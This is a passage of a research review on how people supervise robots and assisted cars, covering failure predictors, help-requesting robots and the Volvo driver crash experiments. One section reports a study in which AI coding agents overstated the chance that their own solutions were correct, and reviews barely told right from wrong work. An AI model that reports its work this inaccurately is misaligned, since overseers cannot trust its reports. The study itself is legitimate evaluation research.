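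These comparisons are tentative, partly because only five participants were experienced and only 19 people rated their confidence. The overall difference in area between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.036), which is hard to reconcile with the much stronger results reported for some pairs of groups (p < 0.001).

Human help made a much bigger difference to a learned policy that nearly always failed. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 13 people use a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The policy succeeded in 8.3% of attempts by itself. When participants could override it with a gamepad whenever they liked, the success rate rose to 77.4%, and they were in control for about 44% of each attempt. When they controlled the arm the whole time, the success rate was 34.5%. But people can expect a policy this unreliable to fail on almost any attempt, so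 the experiment measured how well they correct a policy, not whether they can tell which runs will need correcting.

### Foresight or reaction?

The novices in the tunnel experiment usually stepped in before the planned failure, but their explanations suggest they were reacting to earlier problems rather than predicting that failure. They said the robot had stopped, was stuck near a wall or had returned to a tunnel it had already explored. The routes included several delays before the main failure, such as hesitation at an intersection. The novices' timing also varied less than the other groups' did, as one would expect if they were all responding to the same obvious event.

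The mission in which the robot never got stuck tested foresight more directly, because participants could not react to the robot getting stuck. Only a few recognised and corrected its wrong turn, and the robot explored more when left alone than when people intervened. However, the wrong turn came near the end of the mission, and participants who had already used their one waypoint never saw it.

A cleaner way to test anticipation is to stop a recording before the outcome. In *Bad Idea, Right?*, Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024) showed people 30 short videos of humans and robots in situations that could end well or badly, such as someone swinging on a rope towards a branch. When each video stopped, participants said whether the situation would end "well" or "poorly", and then they watched what happened.

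The researchers wanted to know whether a robot could read people's expectations from their faces, so they used the participants' answers to label webcam recordings of their faces. They did not score the answers against the real outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how often people were right. Some answers may not have reflected what people saw. In pilot tests, participants sometimes reasoned about why a video existed, for example assuming that a dangerous jump must have gone well if someone had made the video public.

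The recordings show that some people reacted before the outcome. In the last three seconds before the cut, 12 of the 17 measured facial movements were stronger on average when people expected a bad ending. But programs trained on these movements could hardly tell the two expectations apart. Across all participants, the best program was right 54.5% of the time, barely above the share of frames that came from videos people expected to end well (about 53%). Among the 14 most expressive participants, the best program was right 60.2% of the time.

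In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) later gave the same recordings to other research teams. Their own baseline program ranked a clip labelled "poorly" above one labelled "well" about 56% of the time (a score of 0.564, where 0.5 is chance). Three teams submitted programs, and each beat the baseline on at least one of the challenge's tasks.

Whether people can anticipate a failure probably depends on whether it has visible warning signs. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) describes onlookers whose reactions built up slowly as a robot shook back and forth before falling, although some people never reacted to anything. A gripper that closes smoothly just short of a bowl gives much less warning. People watching traffic recordings predict accidents better as the accident gets closer, so they are most accurate when there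 is the least time left to act.

### How a runtime failure predictor works

Software can look for warning signs that a person beside the robot can't see. The predictor built by Römer and colleagues, called FIPER, monitors both the images a policy receives and the actions it proposes. It is designed for policies that learn from human demonstrations and can propose different actions for the same image. It works in five steps:

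1. The researchers record successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They don't need any examples of failure.
2. Two small neural networks process the policy's internal summary of each camera image. One has fixed random settings, and the other learns to copy its output on the successful runs. The copy is good for familiar scenes and poor for new ones, so the gap between the two outputs measures how unfamiliar the scene is.
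3. At each decision, the policy proposes a batch of possible action sequences. The software calculates their entropy, which is high when the proposals are scattered.
4. The software adds up each score over a short window of recent decisions, so that one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.
5. The successful runs supply a threshold for each score. The alarm sounds only when both scores are above their thresholds.

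FIPER uses entropy because a policy may have several good options. Suppose the policy proposes eight ways around a box, and the software sorts them into eight bins by direction. If four go left and four go right, the proposals differ widely, but the entropy is only 1 bit because they fall into only two bins. If each falls into a different bin, the entropy is 3 bits, and the policy has no clear plan.

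Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and its proposals can be briefly scattered during a run that goes well. The researchers tested several versions on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They changed the scenes to make the policies fail more often.

| Rule for the alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Share of the allotted time gone at a correct alarm |
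|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, best overall thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign, one constant threshold for each | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first version did best on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and speed. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78% and ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold type and window length based on how well they worked on the same tasks.

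The false alarms could be a serious problem for an operator. If a robot fails in 20 of 100 runs, the first version would catch about 18 failures and flag 28 good runs, so only 39% of its alarms would be correct. If the robot improved and failed in only 5 of 100 runs, about 12% of the alarms would be correct. With 20 failures in 100 runs, about half of the stricter version's alarms would be correct, but it would miss more than a quarter of the failures.

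Users can set a limit on how often FIPER flags good runs, but that limit is mathematically guaranteed only under conditions like those of the recorded runs. The guarantee doesn't cover the thresholds that performed best, and it doesn't limit how many failures FIPER will miss.

### Alarms that come after the failure has started

The last column of the table doesn't measure lead time. An alarm 30% of the way through a run is useful if the robot drops the rope halfway through, but not if it dropped the rope at the start and spent the rest of the run failing to recover.

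Ahmed and colleagues compared the timing of their alarm with when each failure began. Their method, MIND, splits the activity inside a policy into features and names those that reliably match a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". Unlike FIPER, it learns from both successful and failed runs. It raises an alarm when the pattern of named features starts to look like a failure.

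MIND mostly detects failures already in progress. In simulation, it caught 99% of one policy's failures and flagged only 3% of its successful runs, but half of its alarms came at least 10 time steps after the failure began. With another policy, OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of the alarms came before the failure.

Such a detector can still be faster than a person. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Operators usually stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so the alarms came at roughly the moment of failure. Two seconds could be enough to stop a failure that is still unfolding, such as a pot sliding towards the edge of the stove, but it is too late once the gripper has dropped a can.

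On a cup-stacking task, the MIND alarm caught every failure involving the second cup but none involving the first. The first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any stage the alarm had learned to recognise.

MIND is also meant to explain the failure. Its alarm score is a weighted sum of named features, so the software can calculate each feature's contribution. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the explanation is that the policy was set to close the gripper too early. A language model then turns the main contributions into a short note.

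The notes are much less reliable than the alarms. They named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and for 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could check. A simple rule that used the same information did about as well in simulation. On the stove task, the notes often confused failing to pick up the lid with failing to place it. An operator who believed such a note would watch the wrong part of the next attempt. Ahmed and colleagues checked the notes against records of what the robot did but didn't test them with operators, so the notes' effect on people's responses is unknown.

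### Robots that ask for help

If a robot can detect when it needs help and ask for it, its supervisor has less need to predict the failure. Most participants in the tunnel experiment preferred the robot to ask for help, and all but two said they would help if it did. A request could also prompt action from people like the restaurant visitors who noticed the robot waiter's mistake but didn't press the button.

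Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to request help for a robot. It learned from simulated missions based on data from the tunnel experiment. At each moment, it could let the robot continue or ask for help. The software gained a point when the robot explored somewhere new and lost one when it didn't. A request that led to a useful intervention earned between 6 and 11 points, while an unnecessary request lost a point. The software also learned to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and with help.

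The researchers tested the requests with 20 people, most of them novices, who supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules and one with the learned alerts. The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Throughout each session, participants also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly in its camera images.

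| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more than with the fixed rules, and participants reported a lower workload even though they were supervising and checking images at the same time. Recovery after an alert was about three seconds faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

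In simulation, good timing made up for a lack of skill. The robot explored an average of 217 square metres with learned alerts and interventions modelled on those of novices, compared with 199 with fixed rules and interventions modelled on those of experts. Unlike real people, though, the simulated helpers always responded immediately.

The researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, because a robot that made progress after a request for help might have freed itself anyway. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions made a difference.

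Only the robot's requests for help were learned in this experiment. It navigated with a conventional planner. Most of its failures left it waiting safely for help, but a robot arm with a learned policy can fail before it has time to ask.

### When the system is confidently wrong

All these aids depend on some internal sign of trouble, which some failures may not produce. The policies that went for the soup instead of the tomato sauce, for example, were repeating a practised movement in a familiar scene, so their proposed actions could have agreed closely with one another. FIPER would probably miss a mistake like this, because it examines images and actions, and Römer and colleagues tested it only on single-task policies.

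A second AI model can check whether a policy's proposed actions match the instruction, but it may be overconfident too. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used a vision-language model to choose among a policy's proposals, based on descriptions of what each would lead to. When all the proposals were bad, the model sometimes chose one anyway.

The method adds "none of the above" to the options and uses labelled examples to set a cut-off. The robot keeps every option that the checker rates above it. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the user what they meant, and if only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to step in. For example, a user might ask for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If the checker gives one hole a 42% chance and another 39%, the robot asks whether the user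 wants left or right. The method improved results by 30% in ambiguous situations, but its statistical guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the labelled examples.

Software agents have the same problem when they judge their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents based on three leading models of early 2026. Another agent based on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

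| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Newer models solve many more tasks, so the size of these gaps is probably out of date. The overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. After a simple adjustment based on past results, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates matched its success rate almost exactly. But users can't use such an adjustment to identify which solutions are wrong. Given one correct solution and one incorrect one, the reviewers rated the correct one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

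Watching an agent's confidence during a task didn't help much either. Claude's confidence estimates fell in 97% of the runs and GPT's in 71%, but by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. A supervisor who stepped in at every fall would have stopped nearly all of Claude's runs and most of GPT's.

A second opinion from a different model was no safer. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the agents started work on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs lowered their confidence by up to 15 percentage points and in one case exposed a flaw that an ordinary review had missed.

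### How people use imperfect alerts

An accurate report of a robot's confidence doesn't help if the operator ignores it. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed in which robots reported how well they expected to perform, but the reports didn't account for the operator's experience. This caused problems with trust and performance, especially among novices, who ignored the robots' confidence levels. Sheidlower's participants, by contrast, responded to the success rates they saw before a task.

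The outdoor experiment best shows how people use alerts that are sometimes wrong. More than a third of the learned alerts and more than half of the fixed-rule alerts did not lead to an intervention followed by progress. These figures include failed interventions, so they don't show how often people ignored an alert. Participants could decide that the robot didn't need help, and they still relied mainly on visible signs, such as the robot slowing down or returning to places it had already been. They said the alerts were most useful as reminders when they were busy checking images.

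People hardly seemed to notice which alerts were better. On average, they rated the learned alerts 5.29 for usefulness and the fixed rules 5.21, and their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three sessions. The researchers suggest the fixed rules felt trustworthy because they responded to obvious signs people already looked for, such as the robot stopping. If so, operators may be slow to trust an alarm that responds to something they can't see, even when it gives them more time.

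The experiment did not separate the effect of more accurate alerts from that of fewer interruptions. It also did not test how people who had learned to rely on the alerts would respond to a failure without one. With FIPER's stricter thresholds, 28% of failures would trigger no alert. An operator who had turned to other work because the alerts were usually reliable would probably notice those failures later than someone who had kept watching.

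## Drivers who watched the hazard and still crashed

An operator who never looks away may still fail to act because they expect the machine to deal with the problem. The clearest evidence comes from assisted cars, which steer and keep a distance from other traffic while the driver supervises. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise such a car on a test track. After the car had driven almost faultlessly for about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary obstacle. In the two experiments where the assisted car did not respond to the obstacle, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it.

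### Three experiments on one track

None of the employees worked on automated driving. The assisted car followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h on a rural circuit with no other traffic. The obstacle was either an inflatable model of a car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could glimpse it from a curve 11 to 14 seconds before reaching it, and then the lead car hid it again. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later detailed study of the video recordings, reports that the obstacle was about 60 metres away when the lead car pulled out, which is about three seconds at 70 km/h.

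| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | The car can drive itself for the whole trip, but please supervise it | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | A 30-minute class, which explained that the car does not detect objects on the road |
| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half the drivers, also to keep their hands on the wheel |
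| Obstacle | Model car | Garbage bag | Model car or garbage bag |
| Did the car brake for it? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | 6 steered away | 5 crashed (31%) | 16 crashed (27%) |

In the first experiment, many drivers stopped supervising. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began to steer before the automatic braking started. The car always stopped in time, so this experiment doesn't show how many drivers would have crashed.

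The reminders in the second experiment largely kept drivers attentive. A message appeared when a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and nobody looked away for longer than eight. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct it, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the garbage bag. All five had watched the road throughout the five seconds before the crash, and none had touched the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

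The drivers in the third experiment had more explicit training, in most cases between a day and two weeks before the test. The class described a case in which the car fails to detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer around it. Almost exactly this happened in the test, and more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

The crashes don't show that the training was useless, because every driver whose car ignored the obstacle had received some instruction and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The class may have worked slightly better than the manual, but a difference of four percentage points means little with only 16 drivers in the second experiment.

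In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. In the last two seconds, though, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road.

### From a good record to a late response

Victor and colleagues attribute most of the crashes to expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the automation to act and it doesn't. The mismatch begins with a long period in which the automation works well. Drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car because it held its lane and kept a steady distance. One reasoned that it would stop for an obstacle because it had braked for the lead car all along.

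That was weak evidence, because a system can follow cars well and still fail to detect garbage bags. In half an hour, the drivers had never seen how the car handled an object in its lane. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes an earlier simulator experiment with a similar result. Drivers who had repeatedly watched their cruise control slow down behind stopping cars seemed to conclude that it would also brake for cars that had already stopped.

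The expectation then changes how drivers interpret what they see. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) applies predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, to driving. In this theory, people respond to the difference between what they predict and what they perceive. Someone following another car expects its image to stay the same size. If the image grows, the driver can either accept that the car is getting closer or brake to restore the distance. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the automation to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting, because they would also see an obstacle approaching just before the automation braked.

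A car that is about to brake late looks the same as a car that will never brake. The first experiment shows how long the two can be indistinguishable. There, the automatic braking began two seconds before impact, when the obstacle was about 39 metres away. At 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second) and the system's maximum deceleration of 5.5 m/s², the stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a = 19.4² / (2 × 5.5) ≈ 34 metres

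so the car could wait that long and still stop in time. Every driver who avoided the obstacle in the later experiments was steering at least one second before reaching it. Someone who waited until the two-second mark to see whether the car would brake therefore had about one second to notice that it hadn't, decide what to do and turn the wheel. Those drivers had never seen the car make an emergency stop, so this calculation shows how long it could seem reasonable to wait, not how long they meant to.

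The measured reactions fit this account. Pipkorn and colleagues divided drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, leaving out four with middling ratings:

| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 seconds before the obstacle | 7.6 seconds before |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 seconds before | 1.2 seconds before |
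| Start of steering | 1.9 seconds before | 1.1 seconds before |
| Crashes | 0 | 21 |

The times are medians, and a driver who never responded counts as zero seconds. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the trusting drivers took longer to act. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about half had started to steer, a third never had their hands on the wheel, and none braked.

Drivers in the third experiment also showed surprise two seconds earlier when the obstacle was the model car than when it was the smaller garbage bag. But they did not start steering significantly earlier, and eight of 30 crashed in each case. Evidently, drivers could recognise that something was wrong without realising that they had to act.

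Failure to notice the obstacle may still have contributed to the crashes. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, although their eyes were on the road when the obstacle first came into view. Among the trusting drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Victor and colleagues think these drivers saw the obstacle and made the wrong prediction, but they acknowledge that people can fail to see things in plain view.

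### What the drivers said, and who crashed

The drivers' accounts mostly support that view. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One remembered thinking at first that the car "might handle this".

One driver in the second experiment was about to steer but held back, expecting the car to avoid the bag. The driver said they would have taken the wheel if they had known the car couldn't avoid it, but they hadn't known they were supposed to act. The manual's instructions were to supervise continuously, as in normal driving, but the driver evidently didn't apply them to the bag.

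Other accounts fit less well. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene, and some pointed out that this was a controlled test in which a collision was probably harmless. Three drivers in the third experiment said they had realised early that they had to intervene, but they still crashed.

The drivers gave all of these explanations after the event, when anyone who had just hit an obstacle had an obvious reason to say that the car should have stopped. Nobody asked them for a prediction before the outcome was known. Pausing the test as the lead car pulled out and asking what the assisted car would do next would have measured their expectations more directly.

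The trust ratings have the same weakness. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Flagging every driver with high trust would have caught all those who crashed, along with 25 of the 55 who didn't. But someone who has just swerved around a garbage bag is likely to report that they didn't trust the car to do it, so the ratings can't show how well trust would have predicted the crashes.

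Behaviour during the drive is more promising, because researchers can observe it before a crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) uses data from 54 of the drivers to build a program that predicts who will crash. Three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, keeping the eyes fixed too narrowly on its centre, and responding slowly to the attention reminders. The first was the most common, seen in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Because a fixed stare can also signal a risk of crashing, supervisors should not be judged only by how steadily they look ahead.

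### Hands on the wheel

Many cars with driver assistance require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which is meant to keep them ready to take over. In the third experiment, half of the 60 drivers had to follow this rule, and a reminder appeared if they let go for more than five seconds. Of these 30 drivers, 28 had their hands on the wheel well before the obstacle appeared.

The rule did not make drivers respond sooner. Drivers with the rule started steering a median of 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for those without it, a difference well within chance. Nine of the 30 drivers with the rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. A modest benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed in groups this small, but there was no sign of a large benefit.

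Pipkorn and colleagues limit this conclusion to obstacles straight ahead. If a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may feel it move and resist by reflex, but the driver feels no such movement when the car drives straight towards a garbage bag. They cite an earlier experiment that required drivers to hold the wheel if they ignored reminders to watch the road. This requirement helped people respond when the car drifted out of its lane.

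### Training that matched the car, or didn't

Russell and colleagues at Virginia Tech separated what drivers had heard about the car from what it could do, which the Volvo experiments had not done. They tested 96 drivers in a modified Infiniti. For half of the drivers, the car stayed centred in its lane and managed most curves, while for the other half it wandered between the lane markings and needed help with curves. Within each half, some drivers learned in training that they would need to intervene only in rare circumstances, and others that they probably would need to. The training therefore matched the car's steering for half the drivers and contradicted it for the rest.

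Everyone drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched a video. On the seventh of 12 track runs, each driver faced an unexpected hazard. For some, a safety driver in the back seat secretly steered the car over the lane marking. For others, the car ahead swerved away to reveal a vehicle that had slowed from 40 to 20 miles per hour. Their own car gave no warning in either case.

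| | Effect of training that promised more capable steering |
|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel on public roads | Odds about three times as high, whichever car people drove |
| Hands off the wheel just before the surprise | Odds about three times as high |
| Eyes off the road on the track | About 6 percentage points more, but only in the more capable car |
| Time until the surprise was over | No significant effect |
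| Trust in the steering | No significant effect |

So a few sentences of training changed how people supervised the car, even after they had experienced its steering. But the effects on what they did with their hands were only just statistically significant, and the true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to a ninefold difference in the odds.

The evidence that training did not affect how drivers responded to the surprise is limited. The training differed only in what it said about steering, so the difference was relevant only to drivers who experienced the lane departure. The slowed vehicle tested the cruise control, which was the same in every car. The researchers also measured when the event was over rather than when the driver first reacted.

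Several drivers were alert and looking ahead but chose not to brake for the slowed vehicle, saying they wanted to "see what the car would do". The cruise control could handle this situation, so waiting worked. The same decision would have ended in a crash on the Volvo track, where the car ignored the obstacle. The two situations look much alike to the driver until the car brakes or fails to.

Experiencing a failure had a broader effect than the training. After the failure, the odds that drivers had their hands off the wheel fell by about half, and the share of time they looked away during the video task fell by 8 percentage points, even though the researchers had told them that no more surprises were planned. Their stated trust did not fall significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

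Extra caution after one kind of failure may not carry over to another. In Volvo's second experiment, nearly a third of the drivers still hit the bag 15 minutes after the lane drift. One possible reason is that the car corrected the drift by itself if the driver did nothing, which could have taught the most passive drivers that waiting was safe.

### Drivers who take over early

People who use an assisted car every day have far more chance to learn its weaknesses than someone on a half-hour test drive. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which extends assisted driving from highways to other roads. Tesla's software uses neural networks to interpret camera images, so it is closer to a learned policy than Volvo's test car was.

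These drivers often switched the system off before anything had gone wrong. Failures, including anticipated ones, were among the most common reasons, with 138 mentions. Drivers described taking over to prevent a possible collision when they trusted their own skills more than the car's. Many also had a list of places and conditions to watch for:

| Reason for switching off | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Turns other than unprotected left turns | 186 |
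| Objects and events, such as potholes, parked cars and emergency vehicles | 149 |
| Ramps, merging lanes and splitting lanes | 87 |
| Heavy or complex traffic | 80 |
| Bad weather | 75 |

A program produced these counts by looking for related words close together in the transcripts, so they only roughly show how often each problem came up. They also don't show how many drivers shared a concern. Some mentions refer to occasions when the car switched itself off.

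Still, the interviews suggest that experienced users form a working idea of when the system will fail, based on conditions they can see while driving. They also know that this idea can go out of date. Drivers mentioned new software releases 35 times. Some tested each version to find its limits, and others avoided the system for a while.

We can't tell from the interviews whether the drivers' predictions were right. A driver who takes over before a difficult turn never finds out whether the car would have managed it, and a safe outcome can seem to confirm that taking over was wise even if it was unnecessary. To check, researchers could replay the recorded situation in simulation without the takeover, as Jiang and colleagues did with requests for help from a four-legged robot.

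The people interviewed were also unusual. They came from online Tesla communities, 91% were men, and 30% were engineers, so other owners may be less watchful. *I use it too liberally*, by Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, links the misuse of partly automated cars to trust that doesn't match what the cars can do.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive in a simulator along city streets where pedestrians might step into the road and oncoming cars might turn across it. When people drove themselves, most reacted before the possible hazard became a real one, but when the car steered and controlled its speed, they tended to react only afterwards.

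These drivers knew that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. If they believed it, they had no reason to wait for the car to act, so expectation mismatch can't easily explain the delay. The loss of physical control may be part of the cause, since a person who is already steering and using the pedals can slow down slightly without separately deciding to take over.

The instructions may also explain the crashes. The researchers asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, and half of the hazards never developed, so waiting to see whether a pedestrian would step out was a sensible way to follow that request. An operator whose employer discourages unnecessary stops is under similar pressure and may hesitate even after correctly predicting that something could go wrong.

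### How far the comparison reaches

The Volvo test car used special software to follow a lead car around a known track. It did not run a learned end-to-end policy, in which a neural network turns camera images directly into steering and speed. Its weakness was also unusually simple, since it never reacted to objects in the road. A learned policy's errors rarely follow such a simple rule, so its operators would find it harder to learn when to expect trouble than the drivers who took Volvo's class.

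An operator who sees a robot arm fail in one run out of five gets frequent reminders that it can fail. The drivers had half an hour with almost no such reminders, so their experience is probably a better guide to supervising a robot that nearly always succeeds, which is what developers are trying to build.

A driver sees the whole road and feels the car brake or fail to brake, while a remote operator may have only a few camera views. Every driver on the track had about three seconds to respond once the lead car pulled out, but a remote operator's time varies from one robot failure to the next, and any connection delay shortens it. If the video and the operator's commands together take half a second to arrive, the operator has to decide half a second earlier to get the same result. For comparison, the trusting drivers on the Volvo track started steering only 0.8 seconds later than the others.
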